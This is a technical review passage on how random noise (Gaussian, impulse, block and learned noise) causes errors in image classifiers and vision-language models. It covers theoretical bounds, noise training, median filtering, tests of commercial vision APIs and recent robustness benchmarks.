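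The formula is exact only if a flat boundary separates the pictures the network gets right from those it gets wrong. Ford and colleagues compared its predictions with the nearest errors an optimizer could find for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and for most pictures the two distances were close. However, an error with a different label can be nearer than the formula predicts. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, based on how often noise produced that label. The optimizer found one at 0.189, but it also found an "indri" error at only 0.024.

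A second result in the same paper holds for any network, whatever the shape of its error region. If a network errs on a share $\mu$ of the noisy versions of a picture, and $\mu$ is below one half, then at least half of those versions are within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This follows from a theorem about Gaussian distributions. The result holds only for independent Gaussian noise, and it bounds the distance from the noisy picture, not the clean one.

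### Why random draws rarely find the nearest error

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, gave a limit on the chance of success. They considered noise drawn uniformly from all changes with an L2 size of up to $\delta$, and a flat boundary at a distance $\epsilon$. The probability that one sample crosses the boundary is at most

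$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

When the noise is ten times as large as the smallest adversarial change, this limit is about 1 in 10 million for a CIFAR-10 picture and less than 1 in $10^{300}$ for an ImageNet picture. The formula is consistent with the square-root rule, because the limit rises to about 30% at $\delta = \sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$, where random noise has a real chance of fooling the classifier.

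The exponential decline depends on the picture staying some distance from the boundary as the number of dimensions grows. Sutton and colleagues also constructed a case where the typical distance shrinks towards zero and random noise continues to cause errors at a steady rate.

They tested the prediction by drawing 2,000 random noise samples for each picture on which an optimized attack had succeeded. On CIFAR-10, they trained separate networks to tell two categories apart. At least one sample caused an error on 2.6% of the test pictures when the noise was up to five times as large as the attack's change, and on 40.6% when it was up to ten times as large. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, noise up to ten times as large caused at least one error on 2.5% of the pictures.

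Random noise was much weaker than the attack, but it did far better on CIFAR-10 than the theorem allows. With a flat boundary, 2,000 draws at ten times the attack's distance should succeed on at most about 1 picture in 5,000. The boundary may curve towards the picture, or the attack may have missed the nearest error. Even a modest miss would explain the result, since an error 1.6 times closer than the one the attack found would raise the success rate to about 40%.

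### Noise confined to coarse patterns

Block noise can vary in fewer ways than fine noise. If each 8-by-8 block of an ImageNet picture gets one random colour, the noise has 2,352 independent values instead of 150,528. The effect of this restriction depends on whether someone optimizes the noise or draws it at random.

Fawzi and colleagues analysed an attacker who optimizes over combinations of only $m$ randomly chosen directions in an input space of $d$ dimensions. The smallest successful change is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as without the restriction, or 10 times as large when $m$ is 1% of $d$. The prediction was accurate to within 10% on average for four combinations of network and dataset, with $m$ as small as 1% of $d$. By this measure, taking the worst of 50 random samples is about as effective as optimizing over five random directions, because the largest of 50 standard normal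 draws averages about 2.25, which is close to $\sqrt{5}$.

For random draws, the relevant result is a theorem by Franceschi and colleagues on Gaussian noise with any pattern of correlation between pixels. It also assumes a nearly flat boundary. Suppose that the noise is equally strong in $m$ directions and absent from all others, and that these directions contain a share $s$ of the classifier's squared weights. The noise must then be larger than the smallest adversarial change by a factor of about

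$$\sqrt{m/s}$$

The theorem gives this factor only roughly. At an error rate of 1.5%, the true value can be anywhere from 0.34 to 1.13 times this factor.

In a random subspace, $s$ is about $m/d$, and the factor is $\sqrt{d}$ again. Drawing random noise from fewer dimensions therefore does not in itself make it more harmful. Coarse noise does more harm than fine noise of the same strength only if the classifier is unusually sensitive to coarse patterns.

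Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, added random noise made from only the broadest waves to 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tested a ResNet-50 on them. At equal RMS change, the noise caused the most errors when they kept the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, which leaves waves at least 16 pixels long horizontally and vertically. Unrestricted fine noise caused the fewest. They did not select the worst samples, so this is direct evidence that typical coarse noise can be more harmful than fine noise at equal strength. However, the noise was smooth, without the sharp edges or erased pixels of coarse dropout.

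Guo and colleagues also ran an optimized attack with the same restriction. It succeeded on every picture, with a mean squared change 2.5 times that of an unrestricted attack. An attack restricted to a random subspace with as few dimensions would have needed 64 times the unrestricted attack's mean squared change. If both of the attacks they ran came close to the smallest possible change, the coarse directions contained about 40% of the network's squared sensitivity ($1/2.5$) in under 2% of the dimensions. By the formula above, random coarse noise should then need about a fifth of the RMS change that fine noise needs.

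The next table uses that estimate to give the chance of an error for pictures at various distances from a flat boundary. Both noises have the same RMS change $\sigma$.

| Distance to the boundary | Fine noise, one draw | Fine noise, worst of 50 | Coarse noise, one draw | Coarse noise, worst of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2\sigma$ | 2.3% | 68% | 34% | 100% |
| $5\sigma$ | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 16% | 100% |
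| $10\sigma$ | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 2.3% | 68% |
| $15\sigma$ | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 7% |

Coarse noise is worse in both respects, but for a picture at $10\sigma$ a single noise sample would hardly show the difference. The estimate of one fifth is rough, and real boundaries may not stay flat over such distances.

Attackers who search at random have found coarse samples useful. *Guessing Smart* (2018) replaced Gaussian samples with Perlin patterns because more of them were expected to point towards errors. Guo and colleagues used broad waves to cut the number of tries in one attack to about a quarter, and *GSBA$^K$* (2025) still draws its noise from the lowest 6.25% of frequencies. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019) tested random noise in square tiles, the closest of these to block noise. Convolutional networks were not robust to it, and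 the most damaging tile size was the same for every architecture and noise strength tested.

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found that restricting optimized attacks to low frequencies helped significantly only against networks with defences, not against normally trained ones. This partly counts against the idea that coarse noise is more effective, but it is compatible with the results for random noise. An optimizer can find the few fine patterns that fool a normal network, while random sampling almost never will, so random sampling benefits more from coarse patterns.

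### Reporting both scores

An experimenter who has drawn 50 samples per picture can report single-draw accuracy at no extra cost, by averaging over all 50 instead of keeping only the worst. The same samples also give the score for any smaller number of draws. If $f$ of a picture's 50 samples caused errors, the chance that $k$ of them, picked at random, include no error is

$$\binom{50-f}{k}\Big/\binom{50}{k}$$

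If a classifier mislabels a picture under 5 of 50 noise samples, the chance that it labels the picture correctly under every sample drawn without replacement is 90% for one draw, 31% for ten and 0 for fifty. Averaging these chances over all pictures gives the worst-case accuracy for each number of draws from one to 50.

Publishing this curve for each type of noise would show why coarse noise ranked worst in 2021. The noises would need equal RMS change, with density and block size fixed so that only the random pattern varies. If coarse noise is already worse at one draw, its typical samples are more harmful. If the curves start together and separate only as the number of draws increases, coarse noise ranked worst because its samples differ more from one another.

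## What training on noise and filtering it out show about brittleness

Retraining a network on noisy pictures can show why it misclassified them. If accuracy recovers, the noise had left enough information to classify the pictures and the network had the capacity to use it, so the only problem was that it hadn't been trained on such pictures.

### A small share of noisy training pictures

*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* applied this test to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained the network on 45,000 images, varying the share with added noise from 0% to 100%, and repeated each run ten times.

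After training on clean pictures alone, the network classified about 93% of clean pictures correctly, but only about 25% when salt-and-pepper noise replaced 20% of the pixels. Adding the same noise to 10% to 20% of the training pictures raised accuracy on noisy pictures to about 91%, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 91% or more. Training on noise therefore restored about 66 of the 68 points lost, so lost information can explain at most about two points of the drop.

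The network recovered less fully from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, which has about twice the energy even after clipping.

Training on noise was not enough for every network, though. In 2017, Nazaré, Paranhos da Costa and colleagues, in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Noisy Images*, trained a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10 pictures that all had 20% salt-and-pepper noise. It classified 69.0% of such pictures correctly, compared with 81.9% for a network trained and tested on clean ones. This loss of 13 points is much larger than the ResNet-18's two. The smaller network's lower capacity probably explains part of the difference, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

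### Training on many transformations

To defend against their 24 transformations, Sehwag and colleagues replaced every picture at each training step with one randomly transformed version. They also tried training on the worst of ten versions, which took about six times as much computation and gave similar accuracy.

Training a single ResNet-50 on all 24 transformations raised its average worst-of-50 accuracy on ImageNet from 21.4% to 50.0%, and its accuracy on clean pictures from 68.4% to 71.8%. Its average accuracy against the six noises rose 38.1 points, from 14.6% to 52.7%. Networks that each trained on just one noise gained 37.3 points against that noise. One network could therefore learn to handle all six noises about as well as six separately trained networks, while also learning to handle many other transformations.

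A network trained on one type of noise gained an average of only 6 points against the other five types, or 8 points on the ten-category subset. On both datasets, robustness spread less between types of noise than between transformations in any of the other four groups. We can't tell from these averages whether training on fine noise helped against coarse noise.

Coarse noise remained among the hardest transformations after training, so a lack of such training may explain most of the damage but not the full ranking of transformations by difficulty. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because the worst of 50 block patterns often hides the object.

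### Training on learned noise

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) trained the classifier on noise from their generator, alternating between training the two. Half of the pictures in each batch stay clean, 30% get noise from the current generator, and 20% get noise from earlier versions of it, so that the classifier can still handle the earlier noise. A new generator replaces the old one three times per pass through the training data, because a generator can get stuck on a single kind of noise.

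The table shows the median L2 size at which noise made a ResNet-50 misclassify an ImageNet picture. For the learned noise, Rusak and colleagues trained new generators against each finished network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Gaussian noise | Learned noise | Ratio of the two sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.1% | 39.0 | 15.7 | 2.5 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 75.9% | 74.8 | 31.8 | 2.4 |
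| Learned noise | 76.0% | 136.7 | 95.4 | 1.4 |

Training on Gaussian noise doubled the network's tolerance for both Gaussian and learned noise but hardly changed the ratio between the two, so the network was still especially sensitive to learned noise. Training on learned noise also removed most of that sensitivity. The final network tolerated Gaussian noise with an RMS change of 0.35, up from 0.10, and lost almost no accuracy on clean pictures. This is good evidence that the normal ResNet-50's special sensitivity to some independent noises comes from its training, not its architecture.

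Rusak and colleagues also gave the generator a layer of 3-by-3 filters, so that it could make neighbouring pixels change together. To keep the training about as difficult as before, they had to reduce the L2 size of the noise from 135 to 70. Noise correlated over even this short a distance was evidently much more damaging for its size. But the generator had optimized the noise, so random noise with the same correlation could be less damaging.

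### Why some networks generalize to other noises and some do not

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, were much more pessimistic about noise training. They trained ResNet-50s from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into 16 broad categories, each with a different distortion. Each network did better than people on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look fairly similar to a person.

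Training on a wider variety of distortions did not help. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks, each on every distortion except one of these two noises. The networks scored 11% to 14% on the noise left out. Random guessing would score 6%, and a network trained specifically on that noise scored over 70%.

Yin and colleagues ran a very similar test on CIFAR-10 and got the opposite result. They trained networks on all but one of the benchmark's corruptions, then tested them on the one left out. When that was impulse noise, accuracy on it was 90.2%, compared with 54.3% after normal training.

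Training on Gaussian noise alone also helped against other types of noise. Yin and colleagues measured this on uncompressed ImageNet images, while Rusak and colleagues used the published ImageNet-C files, so only rows that use the same test images are comparable.

| Test pictures | Training | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | normal | 44.9% | 42.9% | 42.1% | 57.2% | 44.5% |
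| Uncompressed | Gaussian noise | 69.6% | 68.2% | 67.9% | 47.4% | 35.8% |
| Published files | normal | 29% | 27% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| Published files | Gaussian noise | 58% | 59% | 57% | 44% | 39% |
| Published files | learned noise | 65% | 66% | 64% | 44% | 43% |

In both studies, training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy slightly more under impulse noise than under Gaussian noise. A network trained only on small changes to every pixel became almost as tolerant of large changes to some pixels. This should not have happened if sparse, extreme noise exploited a separate weakness.

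Impulse noise in ImageNet-C is not very sparse at the upper levels, which makes the transfer easier. CIFAR-10-C is a harder test because its impulse noise replaces at most 7% of the colour values. There, Gaussian training raised accuracy from 54.3% to 83.1% under impulse noise and from 67.7% to 92.3% under shot noise. The transfer was again large, but accuracy remained about 9 points lower under impulse noise than under shot noise. The impulse noise also had more energy, which could explain some or all of that gap.

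As Rusak and colleagues point out, Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise, which is the most likely reason for the conflict. Their salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 95% of the pixels. Before adding the noise, they also converted the pictures to grey and cut the contrast to 30%, which makes any noise more than three times as strong relative to the picture. Their mildest salt-and-pepper noise, at a density of 10%, had an RMS change of 0.16. That would correspond to about 0.53 on a picture with full contrast, twice the RMS change that the strongest impulse noise in ImageNet-C causes on mid-grey.

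Training on strong noise favors a strategy that works on only one kind of noise. After the contrast reduction, all intact pixels lie between 0.35 and 0.65. Salt-and-pepper noise sets the corrupted pixels to exactly 0 or 1, so a network can learn to ignore extreme values and use the rest. Even when half the pixels are corrupted, 99.8% of 3-by-3 windows contain at least one intact pixel.

That strategy is useless against uniform noise, which changes every pixel, so the network has to average instead. For uniform noise of up to 0.35 either way, averaging nine pixels reduces the typical error from 0.20 to 0.07. But with salt-and-pepper noise at 50%, the same average is still off by about 0.12, almost as much as the 0.15 difference between mid-grey and the darkest or brightest part of the picture. Under light noise, the network does not have to choose between the strategies, because a little averaging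 works reasonably well on either kind. Geirhos and colleagues did not examine what their networks had learned, so this explanation is plausible but untested. It does fit the network trained on dropped pixels, whose first filters learned to transmit single pixels instead of comparing neighbours.

Nazaré and colleagues give more direct evidence that the noise level matters. They trained separate networks at different densities of salt-and-pepper noise and tested each one on 21 versions of the test set: the original, five levels each of Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise, and filtered copies of those ten noisy versions. The table shows the average accuracy over all 21.

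| Density in training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| none | 43.5% | 68.2% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 83.0% |
| 20% | 56.9% | 83.4% |
| 30% | 49.8% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 42.8% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 33.2% | 80.0% |

On CIFAR-10, training with moderate noise made the network more tolerant overall, while training with heavy noise left it worse off than training without noise. On SVHN's house numbers, heavy noise did little harm, perhaps because broad strokes remain readable under either strategy. Each of these networks was trained on a single noise density and no clean pictures, so more varied training data might have prevented the decline. Rusak and colleagues mixed in clean pictures and started from a network that already worked, which may be another reason their training transferred so well.

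### The cost in fog and low contrast

Training on noise can also make a network worse at handling other kinds of image corruption. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, training on Gaussian noise lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 10 points in fog and 9 points under reduced contrast. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell further, from 90.0% to 71.9% in fog and from 82.3% to 57.0% under reduced contrast.

Their explanation is that noise training teaches a network to ignore fine patterns and rely more on broad ones. Fog and reduced contrast mostly alter broad patterns, so they damage what the network now depends on. In their heat maps, noise-trained networks were less sensitive to high frequencies and more sensitive to the lowest ones, which supports this explanation.

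Training on adversarial perturbations can reduce accuracy on other kinds of distortion even more. Rusak and colleagues tested a ResNet-152 trained this way, with an added denoising layer. It classified 4.6% of foggy images correctly, compared with 49.1% for a normal ResNet-152, and 9.3% of low-contrast images, compared with 42.8%.

But their own Gaussian training lowered accuracy by only 2 points in fog and not at all under reduced contrast. They started from a normally trained network and kept half of the training pictures clean, whereas Yin and colleagues added noise of varying strength to every picture. Either difference could explain why the results disagree. The trade-off occurs with some training recipes, but a network doesn't have to become worse in fog to tolerate noise.

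### What a median filter removes

Filtering a picture before it reaches the network can reduce noise without retraining the network. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the values in a small window around it. The two windows below come from a nearly plain grey area. In one, noise has turned the central pixel white, and in the other, the central pixel lies just inside the left edge of a black block.

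| Row | One white dot | Edge of a black block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.48, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.49, 1, 0.50 | 0.49, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.47, 0.51, 0.53 | 0.47, 0, 0 |

The median of nine values is the fifth when they are sorted. In the window with the white dot, the median is 0.50, so the dot disappears. A dot ten times as bright would give the same result, because it would still be last in the order. An ordinary average gives 0.56 because it spreads the error over the neighbourhood instead of removing it.

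A 3-by-3 median filter removes a pixel of the block only if most of the nine pixels in its window are intact. This happens only at the corners, where five are intact and four are 0. Elsewhere along the edge, six of the nine values are 0, so the median is also 0. The filter therefore erases a 2-by-2 block completely, because all its pixels are corners, but removes only four of the 64 pixels in an 8-by-8 block. Erasing the middle of that block would require a window 13 pixels wide, which would also erase many real details of the same size.

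Scattered noise can also get through the filter if there is enough of it. On a mid-grey area, the median comes out black or white only if at least five of the nine pixels have turned that colour. With salt-and-pepper noise, this happens at about 1 pixel in 15,000 at a density of 10%, but at 1 in 10 at a density of 50%. Pixel dropout is harder to remove because it darkens every pixel it damages. The filter fails at about 1 pixel in 1,100 at a density of 10%, and at half of them at 50%.

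Nazaré and colleagues measured how much filtering helps classification by training and testing each network on the same kind of picture. On CIFAR-10, median filtering raised accuracy from 72.3% to 76.1% at a noise density of 10%, and from 54.0% to 66.3% at 50%. The networks without filtering did worse even though they had trained on exactly the noise they were tested on, so they had evidently not learned to remove it as well as the filter, which follows a simple sorting rule.

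Filtering Gaussian noise was less successful. Nazaré and colleagues used non-local means, a method that averages pixels with similar surroundings. At a noise standard deviation of 0.2, filtering brought the pictures closer to the clean originals, reducing the RMS difference from about 0.18 to 0.11, but made them harder to classify, with accuracy falling from 66.1% to 62.8%. The researchers suggest that the filter blurred away useful detail.

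Yin and colleagues found a similar limit for a filter that passes only broad patterns. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures that kept only the lowest 45 by 45 frequencies. The filter removes about 96% of the energy of independent noise, but accuracy under Gaussian noise rose only from 44.9% to 49.0%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 76.2% to 70.8%. Noise still lowered the network's accuracy by 22 points. The little noise that survives is spatially coarse, and it lies at the only frequencies the network can use. Clipping adds to the problem by lightening dark areas and darkening bright ones, which the filter cannot undo.

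### Tests of commercial image services

The same simple noises also fooled a commercial service. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested a Google service that lists labels for any picture. They added impulse noise in steps of 5% until none of the labels matched the original ones. On 100 ImageNet pictures, this took 14.25% noise on average, and 35% was always enough. The service labelled a picture of a teapot "biology" at 10% noise. On 40 portraits, it stopped detecting the face at an average of 23.8% noise.

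Gaussian noise had similar effects, but the paper gives no figures for it, so it doesn't compare sparse and fine noise. Impulse noise at a density of 14.25% is also quite strong, with an RMS change of about 0.2.

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran filtered impulse noise with a weighted average designed for it, and Gaussian noise with a smoothing filter. The service then returned mostly the same labels as for the clean pictures and detected the faces again. A filter can only recombine the values left in a picture, using a general assumption that neighbouring pixels are alike, so nearly all of the information must have survived the noise and the errors were avoidable.

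In *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, Goodman and Wei (2019) extended the test to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, using 100 pictures of cats. They report that Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise at densities of only 1% to 4% fooled the Google, Microsoft and Clarifai services nearly 100% of the time. Amazon's service still labelled more than half of the altered pictures correctly, and Goodman and Wei suspect it cleaned up its inputs.

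Goodman and Wei's results look much worse than the earlier ones for Google, but they used stricter scoring. They counted any top label other than "cat" as a success for the attack, whereas the 2017 test required every label to change. Microsoft's service failed to give "cat" as its top label for 42 of the 100 pictures before they added noise.

The researchers could not install filters inside the services, so they tested the defence on their own VGG-19, which had to distinguish cats from three kinds of fish. Filtering combined with more varied training raised its accuracy from 50% to 95% under salt-and-pepper noise and from 60% to 80% under Gaussian noise. The best median filter had a window 11 pixels wide. A window that wide is acceptable for telling a cat from a shark, but it could easily remove the details that separate two species of bird.

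These tests are now seven or more years old and describe services as they were then.

### Where current models stand

Recent tests show little sign of a special weakness to sparse extreme noise. The clearest comparison comes from *StableVLA* (2026), which tests a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera pictures and written instructions into robot movements. Averaged over four sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, the success rates at the three highest noise levels were:

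| Noise | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 79.5% | 60.1% | 34.4% |
| Shot | 77.9% | 52.8% | 35.0% |
| Impulse | 79.8% | 59.7% | 37.0% |

The success rate without noise was 89.7%. Impulse noise and Gaussian noise lowered it by almost the same amount, though at the highest level impulse noise lowered it slightly less. If the levels follow ImageNet-C, the two noises were also close in strength.

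*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) reports similarly small differences for ImageNet classifiers trained with added impulse noise. One had an error rate of 76.7% under Gaussian noise and 77.5% under impulse noise, though such high error rates make the comparison weaker evidence. *SwordBench* (2026) applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to CLIP and other pretrained networks and found that only two fine noises, Gaussian and shot noise, consistently lowered their accuracy.

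Noise still lowers the accuracy of vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. *Mind the Spike* (2026) compared six kinds of image damage on 200 yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains. Gaussian noise lowered accuracy the most, by 8.5 to 22.0 points depending on the model, while JPEG compression and added brightness lowered it by at most 5.5 points.

Salt-and-pepper noise also causes moderate losses in these models. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) trained a simple linear classifier on the image features of Qwen2.5-VL to identify bird species. Its accuracy fell from 85.6% on clean pictures to 80.2% at a noise density of 5%, 75.5% at 10% and 71.8% at 15%. When the model answered multiple-choice questions about the birds instead, accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 65.6% at 15%. The vision transformer tested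 by Athreya and Rosen lost 34 points at a density of 10%, on the much easier categories of CIFAR-10. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that large-scale pretraining has made models more tolerant of this noise. The bird test did not include Gaussian noise, so it doesn't measure the gap between the two types.

Training on damaged inputs still helps at this scale. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) trained a model built on CLIP to recover clean image features from corrupted ones. On a benchmark of questions about photographs, the strongest noise lowered the ordinary model's score by 4.5 points and the retrained model's by 3.1.

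There is less evidence on block noise. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) lists the five most harmful kinds of damage for several models on a set of difficult exam questions with pictures. For Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5, grids of masked squares and other blocked-out areas appear on some of the lists, with losses of 3.7 to 5.6 points. Blur and resampling did more harm, up to 12.3 points, and no pixel noise appears among the top five. These results do not establish that blocks are now worse than fine noise, because the benchmark does not match the strengths of the different kinds of damage, and a block that covers part of a diagram can hide the answer. The 2025 study of CLIP models and military vehicles, which kept the covered area equal, found that small dots did more harm than large regions.

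*Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) tests vision-language models on Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and a single masked region. These corruptions would suit a modern version of the 2021 comparison, which would also need equal RMS change and several block sizes. The models in these tests are mostly open, and some are well behind the strongest commercial systems of late 2026. It is still unknown whether blocks reduce those systems' accuracy more than fine noise of the same strength does.
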